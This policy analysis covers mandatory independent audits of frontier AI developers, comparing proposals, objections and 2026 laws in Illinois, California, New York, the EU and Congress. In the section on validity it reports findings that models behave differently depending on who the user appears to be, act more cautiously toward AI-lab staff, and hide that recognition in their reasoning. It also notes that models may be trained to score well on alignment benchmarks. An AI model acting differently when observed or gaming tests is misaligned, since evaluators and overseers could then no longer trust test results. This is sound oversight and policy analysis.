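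The paper proposes an "auditor of auditors" to supervise the private auditors. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that the United States created after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The AI version would write detailed standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Brundage hopes it could pay better than a government agency, and so attract people who understand the technology, while still having the power to impose fines. The paper also proposes legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. Until the new body exists, AVERI plans to apply what Brundage calls "soft pressure" to auditors, but it would have none of that body's formal powers.

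### Licensed verifiers and protection from liability

In a proposal first released in 2019, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued for giving private bodies a larger role. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argued that legislators lacked the knowledge to write good technical rules and that self-regulation left companies unaccountable to voters. They therefore proposed that governments require companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators. The updated article, Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, keeps this requirement and develops the political objection to industry standards. They argue that democratic institutions should decide how much unfairness or danger to accept in return for innovation, because engineers on a standards committee have no mandate to do so.

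Their example is the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The government sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. An expert group then decides which red-teaming companies deserve a licence, based on whether their methods justify high confidence that a model would not help terrorists produce listed toxins, even under the best available attacks. Developers choose among the licensed companies and can switch. The red-teaming companies compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because the government checks their results and can suspend or revoke a licence. The expert group refines its criteria as it learns, perhaps adding specific metrics.

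This works best where the government can count the results. Hadfield and Clark also discuss self-driving cars, where an agency can compare accident rates to see which private regulator is letting standards slip. With biological weapons there are hardly any outcomes to count, so the licence depends on the experts' judgement of what "high confidence" means. A verifier could then cut corners to lower its price for some time before anyone noticed. Hadfield and Clark also acknowledge that competition may fail if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI. Fathom similarly concedes that a competitive marketplace fits its voluntary tier more naturally than its compulsory one.

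Fathom's proposal is distinctive in rewarding companies that win approval from licensed bodies, which it calls Independent Verification Organizations. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers* reports that this approval would create a "rebuttable presumption" that a company had met a heightened standard of care. If someone later sued, the court would assume that the company had been careful unless the other side showed otherwise. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a stronger version in California's SB 813, which at one stage would have let developers earn a shield from liability. Under the law that passed in September 2026, audits remain voluntary and can help a company limit its liability.

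Legal protection gives companies a reason to volunteer for verification, but it is harder to justify where verification is compulsory, because they would have to take part anyway. If the verifier is lax, the protection also makes it harder for injured people to recover their losses. Anthropic argues that complying with a federal scheme should not bring immunity or a presumption against liability under state law.

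### Direct testing by government institutes

Of the three designs, testing by institutes such as AISI and CAISI has the best direct evidence behind it, since it has already led developers to fix problems before release. A public tester also doesn't need to win developers' business. Anthropic says a government agency would ideally be able to do everything it asks of an independent evaluator, including judging overall risk. It says such an agency could eventually supplement or even replace private evaluators. This role would be much broader than testing models before release.

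Hadfield and Clark think governments are poor at inventing the technical tools this would require, but say governments would also need more in-house expertise to supervise private regulators. A government that can't recruit people to test models will have trouble recruiting people to judge whether somebody else tested them well. The shortage of experts therefore weakens all three designs, though supervision probably requires fewer experts. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, likewise argue that only governments can do some parts of governance.

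The designs share more supporters than their differences suggest. Fathom helps fund AVERI, Hadfield advises it, and one of Fathom's staff co-wrote the auditing paper. Most of the proposals could also be combined. The sharper disagreement is about what happens after a bad result. Fathom says that a draft federal bill released in June 2026 would let state and federal attorneys general ask a court to stop a dangerous deployment, that Anthropic would let government block or deter one, and that OpenAI would give government only an advisory role. Without some such power, an audit requirement would produce information but leave the decision to the developer.

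### What buyers, insurers and investors might gain

Supporters also expect commercial benefits. A hospital or a small bank can't evaluate a frontier model by itself, and Brundage and colleagues argue that a shared audit would mean each buyer didn't have to. If something later went wrong, the buyer could show that it had relied on a recognised assessment, although no court has to accept this as proof of reasonable care. Brundage also expects pressure from investors. He told Kahn that they may demand audits before making very large investments, and that shareholders could sue a listed company without one if a safety failure hurt its share price. These predictions are plausible but largely untested.

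Government purchasing is a surer incentive, because the government can require audits in its contracts. Brundage and colleagues recommend this, with the strictest terms for health and defence. The requirement would affect only developers that want the government's business.

The claim about insurance is better supported, at least as a description of the problem. Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* reports that the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced forms for excluding AI harms from January 2026. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that insurers can't price the risk because they can't see which models their customers use or whether the controls those customers claim to have exist. An audit could supply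 some of that information. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could then offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. They also want governments to require the AI developers they buy from to carry explicit cover for AI risks.

Insurers won't necessarily make audits happen. CSIS points out that the market for cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a system for verifying customers' defences. Insurers learned to price the risk without doing much to reduce it. AI insurers could do the same, or could continue to exclude the worst harms. The most hopeful forecasts also come from people with an interest in them. The AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, has donated to AVERI, and two of the company's staff co-wrote the auditing paper. The Institute for Law and AI would start by making liability insurance compulsory, so that insurers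 would have their own money at stake when they assessed a developer's risks.

### What the argument assumes

The case for requiring audits depends on auditors having enough access to contradict the developer. If the company chooses which documents and staff they see, they may do little more than endorse its own report. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the two highest of their AI Assurance Levels, which would come closest to ruling out deception, are not yet feasible.

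Auditors must also be willing to report what they find. The Institute for Law and AI objects that most current proposals would let developers select and pay the organisations that certify them. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning some of them at random, but offers these as options for governments to explore.

The case for requiring audits assumes that valid tests exist, and more money or better contracts will do less to satisfy this assumption than the others. In its markup of OpenAI's June 2026 proposals for federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the audits and the purchasing rules both rely on methods and certified assessors that "do not yet exist", including ways to measure loss of control. Fathom often compares verification to a crash test. Car makers and regulators know what a crash is and can measure what it does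 to a dummy, but there is no equivalent test for several of the risks that most strengthen the case for compulsory audits.

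## The case against requiring audits now

Opponents of compulsory audits disagree with one another about as much as they disagree with supporters. Some want the public to see far more of what developers do, while others want legislators to require less of them. A reply that satisfies a trade association may not address the objection of a scientist who thinks nobody yet knows how to measure the risk.

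### Claims too vague to verify

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), which discusses the risk that people lose control of AI systems, Ajeya Cotra argues that talk of verifying and auditing is ahead of the science. She wrote it in a personal capacity, but she works at METR, which would probably be in demand if audits became compulsory, so her doubts carry some weight.

An auditor can only check a claim that is specific enough to be proved wrong. Cotra thinks companies' claims about loss of control are too general for that, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine its developers. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether the models simply learned in training to do well on them. She adds that AI systems may suddenly become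 much more capable as they help build their successors, so nobody can confidently put a limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

Cotra would rather have outsiders produce evidence than certify claims. An investigator would form hypotheses about a risk, devise inventive tests, and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Rival developers could then copy each other's safety methods, which they now learn about mainly from public documents because private sharing is socially and legally awkward. Scientists outside the industry, who stand to gain much less from speed, could join the debate over standards. Publishing the evidence would also expose weak or overly friendly evaluators.

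*Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that working out what the rules should be, and then enforcing them, would be far simpler if companies made all their research public. Under current norms, evaluators such as METR have to justify in advance each piece of information they want to publish.

The best reply is that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential, which is the argument Brundage and colleagues make against full publication. Cotra accepts part of this and expects some redactions in any investigation. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in explained its methods but did not include its prompts or code.

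Cotra's objection also applies to some claims much more than others. Even without a mature science of loss of control, an auditor can check whether a company followed its own policy. Some claims about loss of control have also become more specific. The four that OpenAI gave Apollo Research came about two months after Cotra's essay. At least two of them, on what training rewarded and what models did inside the company, concern events that left records. Cotra calls verification a valuable role for outsiders to aim for, and she expects the industry to need shared standards that someone enforces uniformly. She disagrees with supporters of audits mostly about what should come first. She seems right that nobody should certify a model as safe from loss of control today. But developers may not publish the evidence she wants unless someone makes them, and a legal right of access could be one way to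 get it.

### Audits that reassure too much

Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, worries about what happens when people trust an audit they shouldn't. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, he criticizes Fathom's plan for licensed verifiers that developers can choose to use, a narrower target than the title suggests.

Under that plan, a strict verifier would lose customers to a lenient one, so Scholl concludes that verifiers would enforce the minimum the government requires and compete on speed and cost. A lenient verifier might not be penalised for years, and the penalty might be too small to threaten its survival, as he says was true of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. He doesn't expect buyers to insist on rigour either. Buyers of a building usually want strict fire rules, but buyers of an AI model may prefer better features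 to stricter checks, because much of the possible harm would fall on other people.

Assigning verifiers at random could stop developers from shopping around, but Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers better at measuring safety. This is a serious problem for Fathom's proposal but matters less for a compulsory scheme, which could pay randomly assigned auditors from a common fund and pay separately for research into better tests. Scholl's point about buyers also supports the case for compulsion. He does not propose an alternative.

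*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* opposes audits from the opposite direction to the industry. It argues that evaluators assume companies may carry on until somebody shows that a particular system is dangerous, which leaves the public to prove the danger. Instead, it says, developers should have to prove beyond doubt that their work will not kill everyone, and reasonable disagreement among experts about extinction is enough reason to stop them. No developer could meet that standard now, so the proposal amounts to a halt. An audit law could shift the burden less drastically by forbidding a release until an independent reviewer had accepted the developer's safety case. A yearly compliance check would not shift it much.

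### What a mandate would cost

The trade associations mostly argue that nobody could carry out the audits. NetChoice (2026), which represents internet businesses, testified in May against SB 315 in Illinois. In July CCIA and SIIA (2026), two associations of technology and software companies, opposed a similar bill in Massachusetts. Both bills would require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The associations object that the bills call for generally accepted auditing standards when none exist for frontier safety, and that nobody licenses or supervises the auditors. In Illinois, a developer that failed to comply could face a penalty of up to $3 million.

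The two submissions share several sentences almost word for word, so they count as one argument, but it is a good one. Brundage and others who want audits agreed in January that frontier AI auditing did not yet exist. NetChoice also identifies a gap in the Illinois bill, which would prohibit releasing a model that poses an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" but sets no threshold, so an auditor would have to invent one and decide whether a 0.1% chance of catastrophe is unreasonable, or a 0.01% chance.

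The associations want states to study the question first. Virginia has told its technology department to find out whether objective measures of AI risk exist, whether the state could license verifiers, and what it would cost to oversee them. CCIA and SIIA recommend the same for Massachusetts, where the audit requirement would begin in January 2027, only six months after their letter. Illinois's requirement would begin in January 2028, giving auditors both a reason to organise and more time to do it. A study would give them much less reason, because they couldn't count on a mandate to bring them business.

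Some of the duties in Illinois are also easy to check. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists duties to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of learning about them and to send the state summaries of risks from internal use of the company's models, normally every three months. An auditor could verify much of this from dated records. The associations' objection is strongest where the auditor has to judge how dangerous a model is.

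NetChoice argues that money spent on compliance can't be spent on improving AI or making it safer, and that investors and researchers will prefer places with clearer rules. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, has also acknowledged the argument that required evaluations impose costs, especially on smaller businesses. But NetChoice, CCIA and SIIA don't estimate what a frontier audit would cost or how long it would delay a release. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by CCIA's chief economist that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions and doesn't give a cost for audits.

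Without an estimate of the delay, the best guide is the law's design. A yearly compliance audit need not delay any release, but a review that had to finish before each release would, and a developer would mind most if its rivals did not have to wait too. Anthropic's recent training delay suggests that a leading company can survive a wait of about six weeks, though one with less money might struggle.

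The claim that audits would crush startups is weak, at least for direct costs, because both bills apply to large frontier developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems and that each system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A startup that builds its product on another company's model would not have to hire an auditor.

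A stronger objection is that required audits could entrench the largest firms. Much of an audit's cost is likely to be the same for any developer, so it would weigh most on the smallest company the law covers. In Massachusetts, a company that grew past the threshold would become subject to the audit requirement after 90 days, and the few qualified auditors might already be busy with its larger rivals. OpenAI has endorsed compulsory third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. That endorsement is consistent with a sincere wish for scrutiny or with an expectation that the cost would hurt competitors more. Whichever the motive, more auditors and a longer grace period for newly covered companies would ease the problem.

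### Conflicting state rules

The US administration objects mainly to states making the rules. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) does not mention audits. It asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens and not to create a new federal body to write AI rules. It says states should not regulate AI development, because development crosses state borders and affects foreign policy and national security.

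The administration has applied this view to laws much milder than an audit mandate. In February, the White House's one-sentence memo *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) called a Republican legislator's bill "unfixable" and gave no reason beyond the administration's AI agenda. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill would have protected whistleblowers and required safety plans and incident reports, and mentions no audit requirement.

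CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, told a panel in December that inconsistent requirements cost smaller businesses most and might drive some services out of some states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But his example of a direct conflict was about children's online safety, where some laws demand age checks while restricting the personal data needed to make them. The audit bills are more alike. The passages that the trade associations quote from the Illinois and Massachusetts bills describe a competent auditor in identical words, so one auditor could probably serve both states.

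A single national audit requirement would meet this objection better than no requirement. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would regulate audits nationally and originally barred states from adding new audit duties for developers. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, now wants it to set a minimum standard, so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes by the start of December. A minimum standard would leave companies with some differences between states, but a fixed national rule would stop states from responding if Congress set it too low or failed to update it.

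### What deep access could leak

Developers care about the danger of leaks, though neither NetChoice nor CCIA and SIIA raises it. Anthropic, for example, has reserved the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from its embedded evaluators' reports (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

If a developer's training methods leaked through an audit, a rival could save years of work. A developer could never take back leaked weights, and details of successful attacks could help someone cause the harm that the audit was meant to prevent. An audit firm with several clients would be an especially attractive target, because one break-in could expose all of them. Supporters want auditors who can compare companies, but the knowledge auditors need to do this also makes each client's secrets harder to protect.

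However, an assessor can examine a great deal of material without removing any of it. Brundage and colleagues ask for access that is both deep and secure, and METR's staff at Anthropic work on company hardware. Assessors can check many claims, such as a company's claim that it followed its own policy, without access to the model weights. The risk of leaks is therefore more a reason to limit access to what each claim requires and to control where assessors work than a reason to have no audits.

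A company could also keep the most sensitive work in-house. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) compares teams of employees, outside contractors and mixtures of the two, and examines how each choice affects security. Some commenters to NTIA wanted the government to require internal assessments instead of independent audits. Employees would keep secrets inside the company, but they would depend on it for their pay and careers. A mixed arrangement might work better, with employees handling the most dangerous material and an outsider checking their methods and a sample of their results.

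### What the objectors would do instead

The proposals for published evidence come closest to an audit. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* would have companies publish risk reports and flag any redaction that hides something important about the level of risk. Publicly named outside experts with no conflict of interest would review the report and the redactions, then say publicly whether the company had removed key evidence. This would give readers an argument to judge for themselves instead of a certificate.

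Liability would let developers choose their own safety methods but make them pay for harm. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants AI liability rules, although Lau and colleagues report that it also wants compulsory incident reporting and government power to halt catastrophically risky models. Liability deters poorly when the damage could exceed everything the company owns. The White House would weaken it further, since under its framework states should not penalise developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully. That would protect a developer whose model a terrorist used to make a weapon, one of the main risks audits are supposed to address.

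President Trump prefers voluntary assessment. After signing the White House Accord in September, he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (NPR, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord's inclusion of outside evaluation was a concession by his administration, which had distrusted many evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, 2026). But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both comply and still be tested very differently.

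About two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups wrote to the Senate asking for mandatory independent audits against standards set by government. They argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

A regulator that tested and licensed models itself could refuse a release, but it would answer to politicians. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials at the government's testing centre, nominally an independent part of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, criticised an earlier plan under which companies would help to design the review and officials might examine a model without the power to block it.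 A licensing regulator would have that power, but it could still approve models too easily under a government that wanted fast progress. A private auditor paid by developers might do the same for money.

### Access, independence and validity

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as who should bear the burden of proof, and evidence won't settle them, but three are about facts.

People disagree about whether an outsider can get enough access to contradict a developer without creating an unacceptable security risk. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need to talk to people. If he is right, a law that guaranteed auditors access to documents but not interviews would achieve little.

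Another concern is whether auditors would stay independent if developers chose them, paid them or gave them office space. Scholl thinks commercial pressure would make them lenient. Supporters think public supervision, random assignment or a common fund could prevent this. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, expects that embedding auditors among a company's staff would lead to "cultural capture" even if the company didn't pay them.

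The dispute over validity is about whether the available tests can support developers' claims. In August, Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer people from AI laboratories more cautiously. Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, says newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person. If tests can't show how a model behaves when nobody is checking, even an honest auditor with full access could not confirm that the model is safe, though the auditor could report that limitation publicly.

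## What laws and agreements now require

In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, but the requirement doesn't begin until 2028. Neither California nor New York requires them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). European rules often call for outside testing of models but don't require company audits. A bill in Congress would require two kinds of audit, and six companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

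The most important difference for comparing developers is what each audit checks a company against. The Illinois audit and one of the two in the federal bill would mainly check whether a company followed its own policy. Only the other federal audit, for the very largest developers, would check every company it covers against the same standard.

### How two unequal companies can both pass

Two imaginary companies, Alder and Birch, have models that give the same dangerous help with biology. Alder's policy requires two outside teams to test each model for four weeks with its refusals removed. If the model helps the teams past an agreed point, Alder must withhold it until its filters block 99 out of 100 attempts to get that help. Birch's policy requires staff to give the model a multiple-choice test and a senior manager to consider the score.

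Alder's testers find a problem, and the company spends two months improving its filters before release. Birch's model gets a worryingly high score. Its manager reads the score, writes that the benefits justify the risk, and approves a release without filters that afternoon. An auditor who checks each company against its own policy has to pass both, because Birch also did everything it promised.

This kind of audit can make a company with a weaker policy look better. If one of Alder's outside teams had stopped after three weeks, the auditor would have reported a deviation, and Alder would have looked worse than Birch. A company that expects such an audit has a reason to promise little, or to loosen a strict policy before the auditor arrives. Because companies often revise their policies, an auditor would also have to work out which promises applied when.

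The results would differ under a common standard. If both companies had to block 99 of 100 attempts from the same collection, Alder would pass and Birch would fail. But somebody would have to choose the figure and the collection, and stop developers from training their models on that collection. An audit against a company's own policy avoids these tasks because the auditor can work mostly from dated records and interviews. It can also reveal that a company broke its commitments, which is worth knowing even if it is little guide to how dangerous the model is.

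Legislators can narrow the gap between Alder and Birch by listing the topics every policy must cover. Birch would then have to write something about thresholds, safeguards, security and incidents, but it could still promise very little on each.

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Law, bill or agreement | Who is covered | Must an outsider check? | Against what standard | Who chooses the outsider | What becomes public | When it applies | Maximum penalty |
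|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and the Code's safety chapter | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations; the Code covers signatories only | Under the Code, outsiders evaluate the model, with two exceptions; the act alone does not require this | The act's general duties and the signatory's own risk tiers; no audit of the company | The signatory | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where needed to manage risk | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
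| California SB 53 | Developers using over 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties need revenue over $500 million | No | The developer must follow its own policy, but nobody audits this | Nobody | Policy and transparency reports | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Close to California's after amendments | No | As in California | Nobody | Policy and transparency reports | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
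| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yes, every year | Mainly the developer's own policy | The developer | Policy, transparency reports and an audit summary | Audits from 1 January 2028 | $3 million |
| California SB 813 | Auditors seeking state designation | No | State criteria for auditors; no required audit | A developer that volunteers | The state's criteria | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Loss of designation |
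| California AB 1405 | Auditors on a state register | No | Conduct rules for auditors; no required audit | A developer that volunteers | The register | Signed September 2026 | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement (June version) |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Yes, every year | Own policy, subject to federal minimum requirements | The developer | Audit summary and redacted report | Not law; a year after enactment | $1 million per violation per day |
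| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Yes, with a further report at least every six months | A common test of benefits against catastrophic risk | The developer, from a licensed list | Assessment summary and redacted report | Not law; a year after the first licensed body has capacity | $1 million per violation per day |
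| White House Accord | Six signatories | Yes, by promise | No common standard | Each company | No legal duty to publish | Signed 29 September 2026 | None |

### The Illinois audit

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires a large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier safety and must also assess the company's internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit therefore covers whether the company has the people and procedures to keep its promises, as well as whether it kept them that year.

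Law firms disagree about how much of the act the auditor will check. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the act as requiring an audit of compliance with the section on safety frameworks. Wilson Sonsini describes the audit the same way, as does Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Skadden describes an audit of compliance with all the act's obligations, as does Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The narrower reading has better support because DLA Piper quotes it from the statute.

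On the broader reading, the auditor would also examine duties such as providing an anonymous channel for employees to report dangers. Davis Wright Tremaine says the company must give monthly updates to employees who use the channel and quarterly summaries to its directors. Companies share these rules, so an auditor could compare two companies' performance on them fairly easily, but the comparison would reveal little about which company's model was more dangerous.

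The framework audit mainly checks whether a company has a policy that covers the required matters and whether it follows that policy. If the auditor also had to enforce a general limit on danger, such as the ban on "unreasonable catastrophic risk" that NetChoice criticised in the bill, it would have to judge the model itself, and Birch could fail.

Even then, the company needs only to have "substantially complied", according to Latham & Watkins, so an auditor might forgive Alder's missing week of testing. Auditors could reasonably disagree about how many such lapses to forgive. The auditor's report must describe the company's compliance or lack of it, and DLA Piper adds that it must include recommendations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the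 report, so the public may see much less than the auditor wrote.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Beyond that fee, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explained before the bill became law. Wilson Sonsini notes that the auditor must receive unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. Without them, the auditor couldn't tell whether a redaction hid a breach of the policy.

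Cooley compares the new duty with the outside audits that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires of large online platforms. Both require companies to show that their procedures work as intended, where before they only had to document them. Illinois also requires developers to publish machine-readable summaries of their risk assessments. Morrison Foerster says this is meant to help people verify claims about models. A researcher could collect the summaries from several companies automatically, but the figures would still come from different tests.

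### California and New York require disclosure

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. When the developer releases a new frontier model, its transparency report must state how far outside evaluators took part. A developer could truthfully report that the evaluators did very little and still comply.

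A company can also change its framework, but if the change is material, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The company can still lower its standard, though it is harder to do so unnoticed. New York's amended RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Both laws leave regulators to find out for themselves whether a company followed its policy. Wilson Sonsini adds that New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits to enforce their acts, while California lets employees covered by its whistleblower rules sue over retaliation.

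California nearly required audits earlier. The legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have required developers of models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million to train to hire an auditor every year from January 2026. The auditor would have checked compliance with the bill's own duties, including a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. The audit would have gone beyond the company's own policy, although the auditor would have had wide discretion over what counted as "unreasonable". Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering where people would use them.

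In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, neither of which requires developers to hire one. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. Applicants will have to show their expertise, explain their methods and manage conflicts of interest. The criteria are due on the day Illinois's audit requirement starts, so California may not have designated any IVOs by the time developers subject to that requirement need to find an auditor.

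The final law also moved away from a common standard. A version described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee counted an assessment against an "advanced safety standard" as one type of audit. The final definition covers only audits of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. For a frontier developer, complying with state law largely means following its own framework, so the problem of Alder and Birch recurs. A common standard could still emerge, because the agency must convene working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, among others, to identify standards.

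SB 813 gives developers a modest reason to volunteer for audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed one of the identified standards counts as relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case, so a jury could still find the developer careless. Fathom wanted a much stronger protection, a presumption of reasonable care.

AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. In the version CalMatters summarised in June, auditors could not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Auditors who broke the rules could be removed from the register and referred to the attorney general. MLex (2026) calls the two laws a first step towards the infrastructure for future audit requirements. That seems right, since a legislature that later made audits compulsory would already have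 a list of auditors.

### Outside testing under the European code

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, including through adversarial testing, but lets them do this themselves. The European Commission can carry out its own evaluation if it needs to investigate compliance or systemic risks, and it may appoint independent experts to help. These evaluations could become a powerful outside check, but a company doesn't have to pass one before releasing a model.

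The voluntary Code of Practice goes further. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. The company can skip the outside evaluation for a risk if the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model with respect to that risk, or if the company searches early and fails to find a qualified evaluator. The Code suggests a public call open for 20 business days as one way to search.

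Both exceptions make some sense. A minor update shouldn't need a complete new evaluation, and few people are qualified to test whether a frontier model could help make a biological weapon. But the developer is the first to decide whether an exception applies. It must justify that decision in its report to the EU's AI Office, and if it couldn't find an evaluator, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A developer could therefore release a new and more dangerous model with no outside evaluation and still comply with the Code.

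Evaluators under the Code test what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, while an auditor under the Illinois law will check what the company did. In the example, an evaluator might discover that Birch's model was dangerous, which an auditor confined to Birch's policy could miss. But the evaluator might not notice that Alder had ended one of its tests early. Neither the evaluator nor the auditor would apply a shared limit on danger, because each company that signs the Code sets its own risk tiers.

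OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in other ways that it complies with the act. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026, so companies have a financial reason to take its view of their evaluations seriously, whether or not they signed.

### Two audits in one federal bill

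The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, provides for both kinds of audit. Every large developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether it had substantially complied with its own published framework. This resembles the Illinois audit but improves on it, because a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. Birch might therefore have to adopt a stricter policy before being audited.

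The revenue threshold is much lower than California's, but a laboratory that spent billions on a model and had no revenue would be exempt from the federal audit. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether their frameworks, governance and safeguards were adequate, including for models they used only internally. The bill defines protection as adequate if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

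This test is the clearest example of a common standard in any of these laws or bills because it would apply to every very large developer. Birch's manager could no longer settle the matter by writing that the benefits justified the risk, because an outsider would have to agree. Daniel King, who works on AI at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill partly because it leaves detailed technical standards out of the law, which would let verifiers update their methods as models changed.

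That flexibility would make companies harder to compare. Each IVO would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods when applying for a licence. The Under Secretary would have to find the plan adequate, but two adequate plans could produce different results for the same model. Models that pass could also differ in how dangerous they are, because the test weighs risk against benefit. If Alder's and Birch's models posed the same risk of catastrophe but Alder's was far more useful in medicine, Alder might pass and Birch fail. To compare the results, a reader would need separate figures for risk and benefit, which the bill doesn't expressly require.

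An IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't suppress it or negotiate changes before the government saw it. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would correct any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether the plan was adequate. If new information showed that an earlier finding of adequate protection no longer held, the IVO would have to report this within seven days, whereas an annual audit could easily miss the change.

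If an IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, though a final order could be renewed on a new finding. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per day. None of the state audits described here provides a comparable way to stop a dangerous model.

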